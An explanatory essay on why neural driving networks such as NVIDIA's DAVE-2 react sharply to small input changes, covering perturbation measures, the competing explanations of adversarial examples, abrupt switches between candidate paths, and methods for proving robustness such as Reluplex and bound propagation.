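# Why neural driving models are sensitive to small input changes, and what that means for new scenarios

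## What a driving network computes and what counts as a small change

A driving network is a neural network that outputs a control command for a vehicle, such as a steering angle, or a path for the vehicle to follow. Its input comes from cameras, in many systems also from radar and LiDAR (which measures distances with laser pulses), and often includes a record of the vehicle's recent motion. Dean Pomerleau built an early example, ALVINN, in the late 1980s, and it steered a car on public roads. Much larger networks now do the same job, and companies increasingly build driving systems on them.

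People often argue that nobody should trust such networks away from familiar roads. The argument has three steps: the network is highly non-linear; a small change in its input can therefore alter its output sharply; and so nobody can predict how it will behave in a new scenario, meaning a driving situation unlike those in its training data. Each step needs its own support, because the third could be false even if the first two are true, or true for unrelated reasons.

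*Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* (Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues, 2021) describes the trained model as highly non-linear and without any robustness guarantee (a proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set), since small input changes "may dramatically change the output behavior". It only raises the question of how the model will behave in new scenarios, as one reason why engineers need ways to explain a network's decisions. Elsewhere it notes that nobody can list and test every situation a car might meet, but this is just as true of hand-written software and does not depend on non-linearity.

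*Deep Learning based Computer Vision Methods for Complex Traffic Environments Perception* (2022), a review, draws the stronger conclusion and calls the behaviour of deep networks "essentially unpredictable". Its reason is that networks have millions or billions of parameters, which makes them very hard to analyse, and not that they are sensitive to small input changes.

### From camera image to steering command

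*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes how NVIDIA built DAVE-2, a network that is tiny by present standards and therefore a good one to examine in detail. On the road, DAVE-2 takes images from one camera behind the windscreen and returns a single number for each, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. A right-hand bend with a radius of 50 metres corresponds to 0.02, the same bend to the left to −0.02, and a straight road to 0. The team chose the inverse because the radius becomes infinite when the car drives straight.

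Between the image and that number lie nine layers. A layer takes a list of numbers and returns another list. Each number it returns starts as a weighted sum of numbers it received, plus a constant:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Each sum in a fully connected layer covers the whole incoming list, while each sum in a convolutional layer covers only a small patch, 5 by 5 or 3 by 3 in DAVE-2. The convolutional layer slides the same weights across the image. DAVE-2 first rescales the pixel values in a fixed way, then applies five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. Because the patches share weights, its roughly 27 million connections need only about 250,000 adjustable parameters. The team meant the convolutional layers to pick out features of the road and the fully connected layers to act as a steering controller, but they acknowledge that the two roles can't be clearly separated.

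A chain of weighted sums is equivalent to a single weighted sum, so designers put a simple non-linear function between layers. A very common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 and constant −0.5 computes a sum of 0.3 for inputs 0.6 and 0.4, and returns 0.3. If the second input rises to 0.8, the sum falls to −0.1 and the unit returns 0. If that input rises again to 0.9, the unit still returns 0. The unit is called non-linear because the effect of a change in its input depends on the starting point.

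A network of ReLU layers is linear in patches. Within one region of possible images, its output is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, and these pixel weights change at the region's border. How steep the patches are depends on the weights the network learns in training.

NVIDIA trained DAVE-2 by behaviour cloning, a simple form of imitation learning in which the network learns to reproduce what a human driver did. By late March 2016, drivers had recorded about 72 hours of driving in sun, fog, rain and snow, mostly in central New Jersey, while the car logged their steering. The team kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, and sampled ten frames a second from them. For a frame x with human steering command y, the network outputs f(x), and training adjusts the weights to lower the average of (f(x) − y)² over all frames. Backpropagation calculates which direction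 to change each weight to reduce this error.

Recordings of good driving contain few views from a car drifting towards the edge of the road, and a network trained only on them will slowly leave the road. The team therefore added such views, taking some from cameras mounted to the left and right and making others by transforming the images. They paired each view with a steering command that would return the car to the correct position within two seconds.

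*DeepPicar* (2017) gives the standard division between training, when errors change the weights, and inference, when the network processes new data without changing them. On the road, DAVE-2 is therefore a fixed function that produces a steering command for every image, and always the same command for the same image. When Bojarski and colleagues fed the network a picture of a forest with no road, the outputs of the first two convolutional layers looked mostly like noise, but the remaining layers still turn such noise into a steering command.

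### What newer systems output

Research has largely moved from steering commands to planned paths, which are now the dominant output according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A path is a list of future positions, and a separate controller works out the steering and throttle needed to follow it. Engineers can check a path against road edges and other vehicles before the car moves, which is hard to do with a single steering value. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), for instance, takes images from several cameras and the vehicle's recent motion, and outputs 64 future positions and headings, ten for each second of driving.

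Other systems choose from a menu. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SparseDriveV2*, combine 1,024 path shapes with 256 speed profiles, which makes 262,144 candidates. Their network scores shapes and speeds separately, discards most of them, and then scores the surviving combinations in more detail. The vehicle gets the candidate with the highest score:

τ* = argmax s(τ, o)

where τ is a candidate, o the sensor data and s the score. *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* (2026) mixes the two approaches, adding three freshly computed paths to a menu of 8,192 and taking the best of the 8,195. Choosing in this way matters for small changes. Suppose one candidate passes a parked van and another stops behind it, and their scores are nearly equal. A tiny shift in the scores then swaps one manoeuvre for the other, while scores that lie far apart absorb the same shift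 with no effect at all.

Some recent systems also produce language. *Alpamayo-R1* generates a written chain of reasons and then a path that depends on it. Its smaller successor, Alpamayo 2 Edge, generates the reasons only when the situation requires them, according to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026). In *XCoT-VLA* (2026), the Chinese carmaker XPeng reduced the reasoning further, to between two and six special tokens. Such text may not explain why the car takes its path. *Commit2Drive* (2026) reports that in models that output both a decision in words and a path, the two often disagree once the model is driving.

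### One network or several parts

An end-to-end model is a driving network trained as one piece, from sensor data to command or path. The older design, the modular stack, has separate parts for perception, planning and control. Stanley and Boss both used modular stacks. In 2005 Stanley became the first car to complete the desert race set by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and in 2007 Boss won DARPA's city-driving contest.

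Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) explain in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that engineers can trace an error in a modular system to the part that made it, but the error grows as later parts build on it. Training all the parts together tunes the intermediate steps to the final task but makes the system harder to explain. The two designs have also become less distinct. Guan and colleagues point out that many end-to-end models keep internal maps, lists of objects or grids of occupied space, and count as end-to-end because training couples all of these to the final plan.

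The contrast matters less to the three-step argument than one might expect. The perception part of a modern modular stack is usually a neural network too, so a small change in the image can also cause it to make errors. The modular design does make errors easier to locate. An engineer can find out that the perception part missed a pedestrian, whereas DAVE-2 outputs only a wrong steering value.

### Perturbations and their size

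A perturbation is a change to an input that should leave the correct driving action roughly the same. The action need not be identical, because a road usually allows more than one correct path. Guan and colleagues note that a recorded path is the one a human driver took, and that other safe choices existed.

Researchers commonly measure the size of a perturbation in one of two ways. If δ is the list of changes to the pixel values, the first measure is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|, and the second is the Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …). The two measures can give very different comparisons. An image of 200 by 66 pixels with three colour values per pixel, each between 0 and 255, contains 39,600 numbers. Shifting every number by 2, which hardly anyone would notice, gives a largest change of 2 and a Euclidean length of 2 × √39,600, about 398. Turning one pixel from black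 to white instead gives a largest change of 255 and a Euclidean length of 255 × √3, about 442. The two perturbations are nearly the same size by Euclidean length, but the second is more than a hundred times larger by largest change. The claim that a network tolerates small changes therefore means little without a stated measure and limit, and the same is true of claims about sensitivity, the size of the output change divided by the size of the input change.

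The origin of a perturbation matters as much as its size. A worst-case perturbation, also called adversarial, is one that somebody has searched for, usually with an optimisation program, so as to move the output as far as possible within a size limit ε:

maximise |f(x + δ) − f(x)| subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A corruption is an ordinary disturbance, such as sensor noise, blur, glare or rain, that nobody designed to fool the model. Testing with random noise shows how the network usually performs but gives little information about the worst case. A network may steer steadily on a million random samples and still steer badly under a perturbation of the same size that was not among them.

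Other changes are made to the physical scene rather than to the image file, such as a sticker on a sign or a patch of paint on the road. The camera records these from changing distances and angles and in changing light, so the same sticker may cover a handful of pixels at first and a large part of the frame a second later. Someone may have designed the change to mislead the network, or it may have been made for an unrelated reason.

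Some changes are hard to classify under this definition. Raindrops on the lens don't change the correct action, but heavy rain on the road does, because a careful driver slows down. A fair test with rain has to separate the two. Bojarski and colleagues use "perturbations" for the shifted and rotated views in their training data, but these fall outside the definition because the correct steering differs for each view. Unfamiliar situations are a separate matter. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) treats small artificial perturbations and data from outside the training distribution as two distinct weaknesses of deep networks.

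### The traffic light

A traffic light turning from green to red is the hard case for the definition, because it should affect the driving but can be a smaller change than faint grain, which should not. Suppose that each lamp covers 16 pixels in the 200-by-66 image, and that the switch changes one colour value by 200 in each of the 32 pixels, about a quarter of one per cent of the image. The Euclidean length of that change is 200 × √32, or about 1,131. Grain that shifts every value in the image by 6 has a length of about 1,194.

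So the change of light is small on one common measure, but it is not a perturbation, because the correct action changes with it and the network should respond sharply. The second version of NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths on recorded drives, enforces this by multiplying the rest of the score by compliance with traffic lights (*Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, 2026). A plan that scores zero on the light therefore scores zero for the whole scene, however smooth it is.

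The largest-change measure does a little better, since it gives the light a score of 200 and the grain a score of 6. But it would also give a dead pixel a score of up to 255, and a distant light in fog might change its few pixels by very little. No pixel distance measures how much a change matters on the road, so someone who understands driving has to judge that.

Zablocki and colleagues discuss a method that looks for the smallest change to a scene that would have made the car stop instead of driving on. If that change is a red lamp, the network is responding to the right thing. If an equally small change to a patch of sky would also stop the car, something is wrong. The second step of the argument should therefore say that sensitivity counts against a network only when the network responds sharply to a change that should not matter. Some sensitivity is necessary, because a network with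 none would output the same path for every image.

### Recorded data and moving vehicles

An open-loop test runs a network on recorded data, so the network's output does not affect the images that follow. In a closed-loop test, the output moves a real or simulated vehicle, which changes the next input.

NVIDIA tested DAVE-2 in closed loop, both in a simulator and on the road. The simulator took video from human drives, used the network's steering command to update the position of a virtual car, and redrew the next frame as the camera would have recorded it from there. Whenever the virtual car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator put it back and counted an intervention. Each intervention counted as six seconds of non-autonomous driving, so ten in ten minutes would give 90 per cent autonomy. On a typical road drive from NVIDIA's office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands,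 the network steered about 98 per cent of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. Bojarski and colleagues wrote that the network's robustness, and methods to verify it, still needed work.

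## How a small input change becomes a large output change

For a driving network f that returns one steering angle, the sensitivity at an image x to a change δ is

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| / ‖δ‖

If a change of length 0.5 to the input image moves the steering angle by 2 degrees, the sensitivity is 4 degrees per unit of length. Another change of the same length may not move the angle at all, so the sensitivity for a single image depends on the direction of the change.

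The gradient, ∇f(x), makes these manageable. It is a list with one slope for each pixel value, namely the rate at which the output moves when that value alone changes. For small changes the effects add up:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

where g₁ to gₙ are the slopes. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, derive the standard attack on image networks from this approximation. An attacker who may change every value by at most ε raises the values with positive slopes by ε and lowers the others by ε. The output then rises by about ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). If the limit applies to the Euclidean length instead, the best change points along the gradient, and the sensitivity it reaches is the gradient's own length, √(g₁² + g₂² + …).

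The gradient describes the surroundings of one image, while the Lipschitz constant covers a whole region of images. It is the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of images x and x′ in the region. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe it as a worst-case gain. If L is 4 degrees per unit, no change of length 0.1 can move the steering by more than 0.4 degrees anywhere in the region. A large L is less informative, because one steep spot is enough to produce it.

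### Linear pieces and multiplied slopes

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the linear patches, or pieces, of a ReLU network with an example small enough to check by hand. Their toy network takes a person's age a and income m, in thousands of dollars, and returns a loan-approval score and a premium:

score = ReLU(−1.7a + m + 3)

premium = ReLU(2a − 1.3m + 3)

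Suppose the person is 20 and earns 30, and their income rises steadily to 50 by age 30. The score stays at 0 until age 23⅓, then climbs by 0.3 a year. The premium starts at 4 and falls by 0.6 a year until age 26⅔, then stays at 0. The ten years therefore consist of three pieces, each with a constant gradient, and the gradient changes only where a ReLU switches on or off.

Real networks have far more pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the pieces along straight lines from a black image to a small photograph. Excluding outliers, the average was about 2,600 in the smallest of three image classifiers and about 14,000 in the largest.

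Within a piece, every ReLU stays either on or off, so the slopes of successive layers multiply. If each layer has a single unit, this is ordinary multiplication: weights of 3, 4 and 5 turn an input change of 0.01 into an output change of 0.6, as long as all the units stay on. For whole layers the corresponding quantity is the norm of the weight matrix W, the largest factor by which the layer can lengthen any input change. A ReLU never lengthens a change, so for K layers

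L ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_K‖

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, calculated these norms for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They range from 2.75 in the first layer to 11 in the fifth, but the product of all eight is about 790,000, even without the network's normalisation layers.

The network's true Lipschitz constant is usually much smaller than the product of its layers' norms, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal changes and halves vertical ones, and the next does the reverse. Each has a norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the length of every change the same. Szegedy and colleagues point out that a small product would rule out harmful perturbations, but a large one does not show that they exist. Finding a tighter bound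 for a large network is hard.

Many newer driving networks also contain attention layers, which compute some of their weights from the input itself. Brau and colleagues explain that such a layer has no Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. The function x² has none either, because its slope, 2x, grows without limit. Between 0 and 1, however, the slope never exceeds 2. Pixel values also have a fixed range, so an attention network can still have a finite constant over real images, but multiplying the weight norms no longer gives it.

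### How tiny changes add up

An output can change a lot even if its slope with respect to each pixel is small. A camera image of 800 by 264 pixels in three colours contains 633,600 values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose the output is a steering angle in degrees and, within the current linear piece, every value has a weight of +0.001 or −0.001. These weights are illustrative. If every value changes by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record, each change moves the angle by about 0.000004 degrees.

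If every change has the same sign as its weight, all the contributions push the same way:

633,600 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 2.5 degrees

If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and what typically remains grows only with the square root of their number:

√633,600 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.003 degrees

The two perturbations are the same size, measured by either largest change or Euclidean length, and hardly anyone would notice either one. But their effects differ by a factor of √633,600, or about 796. For an image of 200 by 66 pixels, the factor would be 199. Testing with random noise therefore gives less information about the worst case as camera resolution rises.

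Experiments show the same gap. On pictures of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a small network's accuracy to zero with changes found by search, which averaged about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51 per cent. In *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019) also used a small change found by search to move one of a steering network's predicted angles from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees.

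### The dispute over the cause

The arithmetic explains how small changes can add up, but not why a trained network responds to changes that mean nothing on the road. Researchers have argued about the reason since 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect and suggested that the misclassified images sit in rare pockets, scattered as densely among ordinary images as fractions are among the real numbers. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) traces the suspicion that non-linearity is responsible to this proposal, since only a very non-linear function could have such pockets.

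Two results in the 2013 paper already fit the tiny-pockets explanation badly. First, a linear classifier with no hidden layers was about as sensitive as two networks with hidden layers. It needed an average distortion of 0.062 before it got every digit wrong, and they needed 0.058 and 0.065. Second, the perturbations also worked on networks they were not designed for, and it would be odd for two networks to have the same tiny pockets. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the digit data, designed perturbations for one and enlarged them to a distortion of 0.1. The other network then misclassified 43 per cent of the images, against 2.7 per cent with random noise of that size.

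Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the opposite explanation, that networks are too linear. They argued that designers choose nearly linear units such as ReLUs because these are easy to train, and that images have so many values that tiny aligned changes add up, as in the example above. If so, an attacker can mislead a network in one step, by changing each value by ε in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. With ε at 0.25, a visible change, this step gave error rates on handwritten digits of 99.9 per cent for a linear classifier and 89.4 per cent for a deeper network. The wrong answers also filled long unbroken stretches along that direction, whereas the pocket theory predicts isolated points.

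Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a highly nonlinear model, a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern. It misclassified 55.4 per cent of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2 per cent. However, such networks generalise poorly.

Tanay and Griffin object that the output for an unperturbed image also grows with the number of inputs, so the relative effect of a perturbation need not grow. They enlarged digit images from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each size. Fooling the classifier on 99 per cent of the test digits took a perturbation of Euclidean length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. They also constructed images of 10,000 pixels whose left half is random noise and whose right half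 is either black or white. A linear classifier trained on these gives the left half no weight and weights the right half evenly. Changing its answer requires shifting the right half past mid-grey, which would change a person's answer too.

A formula in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) helps to reconcile the two sides. If a linear classifier decides by the sign of w·x, the sum of the weights times the pixel values, then flipping it takes a change with a Euclidean length just above

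|w·x| / ‖w‖

Suppose the weights in the 633,600-value example decide between left and right in this way. If the image's contributions mostly cancel and leave a sum of 0.4, changing each value by 0.0006, about a sixth of one 8-bit step, is enough to reverse the decision. If the sum is 300, each value has to change by 0.47, nearly half the range from black to white. Having many inputs is therefore dangerous only when ordinary images give a sum close to zero compared with how much an aligned change can shift it.

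Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the linear premise, which, taken strictly, requires an image and its altered version to lie in the same linear piece of the network. They found many pieces between the two images, and in digit classifiers the attack direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces as a random direction did. The slopes between the images differed from the slope at the starting image by more than 250 per cent on average. They conclude that the linear explanation is false. But the altered images still fooled the networks, so the slope at the starting image can point in a harmful direction even when it poorly predicts how much the output will change.

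Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that real images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible images, so the boundary between two classes can tilt until it runs close to that sheet without reducing accuracy. Suppose two classes differ in a quantity u, which is 1 for one and −1 for the other, while a second quantity v stays between −0.001 and 0.001 for both. The rules "sign of u" and "sign of u + 100v" both classify every example correctly. The first fails only if u changes by more than 1, but the second fails if v changes by about 0.01. Both rules are linear, but only the second depends strongly on v, which does not help to tell the classes apart.

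*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that such directions may help predict the label even though they don't matter to people. It defines a feature as any function of the image. A feature φ is useful if it correlates with the correct label y (here +1 or −1), so that the average of y·φ(x) is positive, and it is robust if it stays useful under the worst small perturbation. Ordinary training selects for usefulness but not robustness, so a network will learn faint patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse.

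"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment that altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it a wrong label, then used that wrong label in a new training set. To a person, the new set looks mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it did well on unaltered test images. If the perturbations had been meaningless quirks of the first network, the second would have had nothing useful to learn from them. A second experiment rebuilt the images to contain mainly the features that a robustly trained network uses, and ordinary training on these images produced some resistance to attack.

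This can't be the whole cause, and Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that it is. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites research that found the same weakness in networks with random weights, which have not learned any features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues separated perturbations that exploit learned features from those that exploit quirks of one particular network. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and checked whether an image altered to fool the original also changed the copies' outputs. A sizeable share of the smallest successful perturbations hardly affected the copies, so these exploited quirks of the original network. Most of the larger ones exploited features that the copies had also learned.

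The quirks were also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues designed perturbations to leave the copies unaffected, random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts restored the correct label in about 86 per cent of cases. With ordinary perturbations, 95 per cent of the images kept the wrong label after the same changes. When they repeated the experiment with the rebuilt images, accuracy under perturbations of up to 8/255 was 2.0 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent for robust training itself.

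Another recent explanation is superposition, the overlap that occurs when a layer has more features to represent than numbers to represent them with. Three features can share two numbers if they point in directions 120 degrees apart, but raising one by 1 then lowers the reading of each of the others by 0.5. An attacker can make many such side effects add up. The experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) suggest that superposition is at least one cause of the sensitivity. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that it is a sufficient but not necessary cause, and that it complements the older explanations. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects superposition to the work of Ilyas and colleagues. In synthetic data with known features, robust training made the network drop exactly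 the non-robust ones, which left fewer features to overlap.

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke linked this sensitivity to model size in 2021. They assume that the training labels are noisy and that the network fits them with an error below the noise level. Under further conditions on the data, such a network can be smooth only if it has many more parameters than it needs to fit the labels. Even a network that large may not be smooth.

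### Whether "highly non-linear" is the right diagnosis

A function is non-linear if its slope varies, and sensitive if its slope is large. The function 1000x is linear, but it turns an input change of 0.01 into an output change of 10. The function sin x is non-linear, but its slope stays between -1 and 1, so the same input change alters its output by at most 0.01.

A better explanation for sensitivity is therefore that the network's output changes steeply in input directions that should not affect the driving. High non-linearity is the wrong explanation, since some linear classifiers fail as easily as deep networks. The steepness may have several causes. *Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives a similar explanation, attributing sensitivity to large weight norms combined with very high-dimensional inputs.

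Some evidence suggests that non-linearity contributes to this sensitivity. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the same input change crossed up to five times fewer linear pieces in networks trained to resist worst-case perturbations. They leave open whether having fewer pieces makes a network robust, robust training happens to reduce the number of pieces, or a third factor causes both.

Non-linearity also makes robustness possible. Suppose a network should output 0 near one training image and 1 near another. A linear function has to rise at a constant rate from the first to the second, while a non-linear one can stay flat around both and rise in between. Goodfellow and colleagues make this point in defence of deep networks, but add that ordinary training does not require such flat areas.

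Non-linearity makes the network hard to predict, even where it is not especially steep. The slope changes from one linear piece to the next, so an engineer who measures low sensitivity at one image learns little about the sensitivity at an image some distance away.

### Jumps between candidate paths

Planners that choose the highest-scoring path from a set of candidates have a second source of large output changes, because a small change in the scores can switch which path is chosen. If passing a parked van scores 0.710 and stopping behind it scores 0.700, a perturbation that lowers the first score by 0.006 and raises the second by the same amount, less than one per cent of either, makes stopping the higher-scoring option, at 0.706 to 0.704. The planned path may then end many metres from where it ended before.

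No Lipschitz constant can describe this step. If the far end of the path jumps by 8 metres at the switching point, it does so however small the input change is, so the sensitivity is 8/‖δ‖ and grows without limit as δ shrinks. Brau and colleagues explain the same thing for classifiers, where the scores can be smooth although the choice of the highest score is not. Smooth scores do provide some protection, however. If no score can change by more than L‖δ‖, the gap between the best two can shrink by at most twice that, and the choice cannot change as long as

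‖δ‖ < gap / 2L

If L is 0.05, a gap of 0.01 protects against any input change shorter than 0.1, and a gap of 0.4 protects against any input change shorter than 4.

Sotoudeh and Thakur found switches of this kind in a network for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. As they varied the distance to an oncoming aircraft, the network advised a weak left turn over one range of distances, except for an interval in the middle where it advised a strong left turn. A test that sampled a limited number of distances missed this interval.

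A planner cannot safely avoid abrupt switches. If its output changed smoothly from passing the van to stopping behind it, some images would produce a path halfway between the two, which might clip the van's corner. The size of the jump depends on which candidate paths have nearly equal scores. When the planner chooses from 262,144 paths, the best two will often be similar, so swapping them hardly moves the car. Near-ties are dangerous when the two paths are different manoeuvres, such as passing and stopping.

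## Why training gives no robustness guarantee, and what can be proved

A driving network f is locally robust at an image x if every image within a stated distance of x produces nearly the same output. For a steering angle, with ε as the limit on the input change and Δ as the tolerance in degrees, the condition is

for every x′: if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ Δ

Only x′ varies here, so the condition concerns the surroundings of a single image. Global robustness lets both images vary within a region D:

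for every x and x′ in D: if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ Δ

Katz, Barrett and colleagues define local and global robustness for classifiers in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Local robustness at an input x requires every neighbour of x to get the same label as x. No useful classifier can meet that requirement everywhere, because an input next to the boundary between two labels has neighbours on the other side. Global robustness therefore requires only that the scores behind the labels change slightly between neighbours. For the same reason, global robustness is possible for a planner's scores but not for its choice between two different manoeuvres.

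Both properties are hard to prove because they must hold for every x′, and easy to refute because a single bad x′ is enough. For a given image, researchers may have a proof that the network is robust, a perturbation that breaks the property, or neither. Zablocki and colleagues' remark that driving networks lack a robustness guarantee means that the proof is missing. The network may still be robust, and showing that it isn't requires a counterexample.

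### What a low training error proves

Training lowers a network's average error on a finite set of recorded frames. A low average error means the outputs are about right on most of those frames, but many functions give the same outputs on these frames and some of them change sharply between them. A low error alone therefore proves nothing about the network's outputs on slightly altered versions of a frame, even if its output on the original is exactly right.

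Two ReLU units are enough for an example:

f(x) = ReLU(k(x − 0.5)) − ReLU(k(x − 0.5) − 1)

This function is 0 up to x = 0.5, rises with slope k, and stays at 1 once x reaches 0.5 + 1/k. Suppose the correct output is 0 for training inputs up to 0.5 and 1 for training inputs from 0.6 upwards. The function fits all of these examples perfectly with either k = 10 or k = 1000. But when the input rises from 0.5 to 0.501, the output rises by 0.01 with k = 10 and by 1 with k = 1000. Test examples from the same two ranges would not reveal this difference either.

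A function can even be steep where the correct output never changes. Three more units can add a spike:

ReLU(k(x − 0.3)) − 2 ReLU(k(x − 0.3) − 1) + ReLU(k(x − 0.3) − 2)

With k = 1000, this function rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 between x = 0.3 and x = 0.302. The training error stays the same unless a training example lies in that interval.

Training does not choose at random among the functions that fit the data. It usually starts from small weights, changes them gradually and often penalises large ones. A slope of 1000 needs much larger weights than a slope of 10, so in the one-dimensional example there is good reason to expect the gentler function. Katz and colleagues also mention a suggestion that the piecewise linearity of ReLU networks helps them give good answers on new inputs.

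But training's tendency to favor smooth functions puts no upper limit on the slope of the network it produces. As Brau and colleagues explain, gradient descent leaves a network with some Lipschitz constant (its largest sensitivity anywhere in a region), but nobody knows its value. Small weights are not enough to keep it low, because in a large image even weights of 0.001 can add up to a change of 2.5 degrees. Szegedy and colleagues reduced digit classifiers trained in the ordinary way to zero accuracy, so any tendency toward smoothness in that training did not protect them.

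Brau and colleagues also point out that how robust a model is and whether its robustness can be proved are independent. Training on heavily altered images may make a network very hard to fool without providing any way to prove it. For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the distance from an input to the decision boundary, so a proof is always available, but that distance may be tiny.

### Checking every case

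The weights are fixed after training, so anyone who has them can analyze the network's function directly instead of sampling it. An exact verifier searches for an input that violates a desired property, such as that the steering stays within Δ of f(x). It writes the network's weighted sums as equations, adds the ReLU rules, limits each input value to the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, and requires the property to be false. Any solution to these constraints contains an image that breaks the property, and if there is no solution, the property holds for every image in the range.

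Without the ReLUs, this would be a linear problem, which computers solve quickly. But each ReLU can be on or off. Fixing the state of every ReLU makes the problem linear again, but n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. This kind of verification is NP-complete. You can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but no known method can find one or rule one out in reasonable time for every network. Many individual networks are far easier to verify than the worst case.

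Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, postpones the splitting. It first solves the linear part, ignoring the ReLU rules, and uses the equations to narrow the range of each internal value. If the sum entering a ReLU must lie between 0.2 and 0.9, that ReLU is always on and needs no split. This was enough to check the 45 networks, with 300 ReLUs each, in a prototype of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu.

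For one of these networks, Reluplex checked at five inputs whether changes of size up to 0.018 could move any score by 0.01, 0.02 or 0.03. At three of the inputs, the network was robust for all three tolerances. At the fourth, Reluplex found a violation at 0.01 in 17 seconds and proved robustness at 0.02 and 0.03 in under 13 minutes each. At the fifth, it found a violation at 0.01 in 5 seconds and one at 0.02 in about two hours, while proving robustness at 0.03 took 10.6 hours on a single machine and 2.5 hours on five.

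Global robustness is even harder to prove than local robustness because both inputs vary. The verifier needs two copies of the network, and fewer ReLUs can be fixed as active or inactive in advance because the inputs cover a larger region. In 2017, Reluplex could prove local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

### Bounding the output

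Most current tools begin with bound propagation, which requires less computation. It takes the permitted range of each input value and calculates, layer by layer, a range that certainly contains every value the network can produce. If the final range lies within the tolerance, the proof is complete.

The calculated range can be wider than the true one. For example, a small network with two units can compute the absolute value |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If x lies between −1 and 1, each unit returns a value between 0 and 1, so adding the intervals gives a range of 0 to 2, but the true range is 0 to 1. The calculated range is too wide because interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent, although they can't both return 1 for the same x.

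The wide range is still safe to use, and it immediately proves that the output stays below 2.5. The output also stays below 1.5, but the range is too wide to prove this, so a tool that has only these bounds must return "unknown".

Splitting the input range at 0 removes the excess. For x between −1 and 0, the first unit returns 0 and the second returns a value between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 1. For x between 0 and 1, the second unit returns 0 and the first returns a value between 0 and 1, so the sum has the same range. Combining the two halves gives a range of 0 to 1, which is the true range.

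Straight lines can also tighten the bound here, without a split. *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) compares enclosing a ReLU's graph in a rectangle, as interval arithmetic does, with enclosing it between straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never exceeds (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) never exceeds (1 − x)/2. These two lines add up to 1 for every x, so the upper bound on ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) falls from 2 to 1. The lines give a tighter bound than the rectangles because they depend on x, the input both units share.

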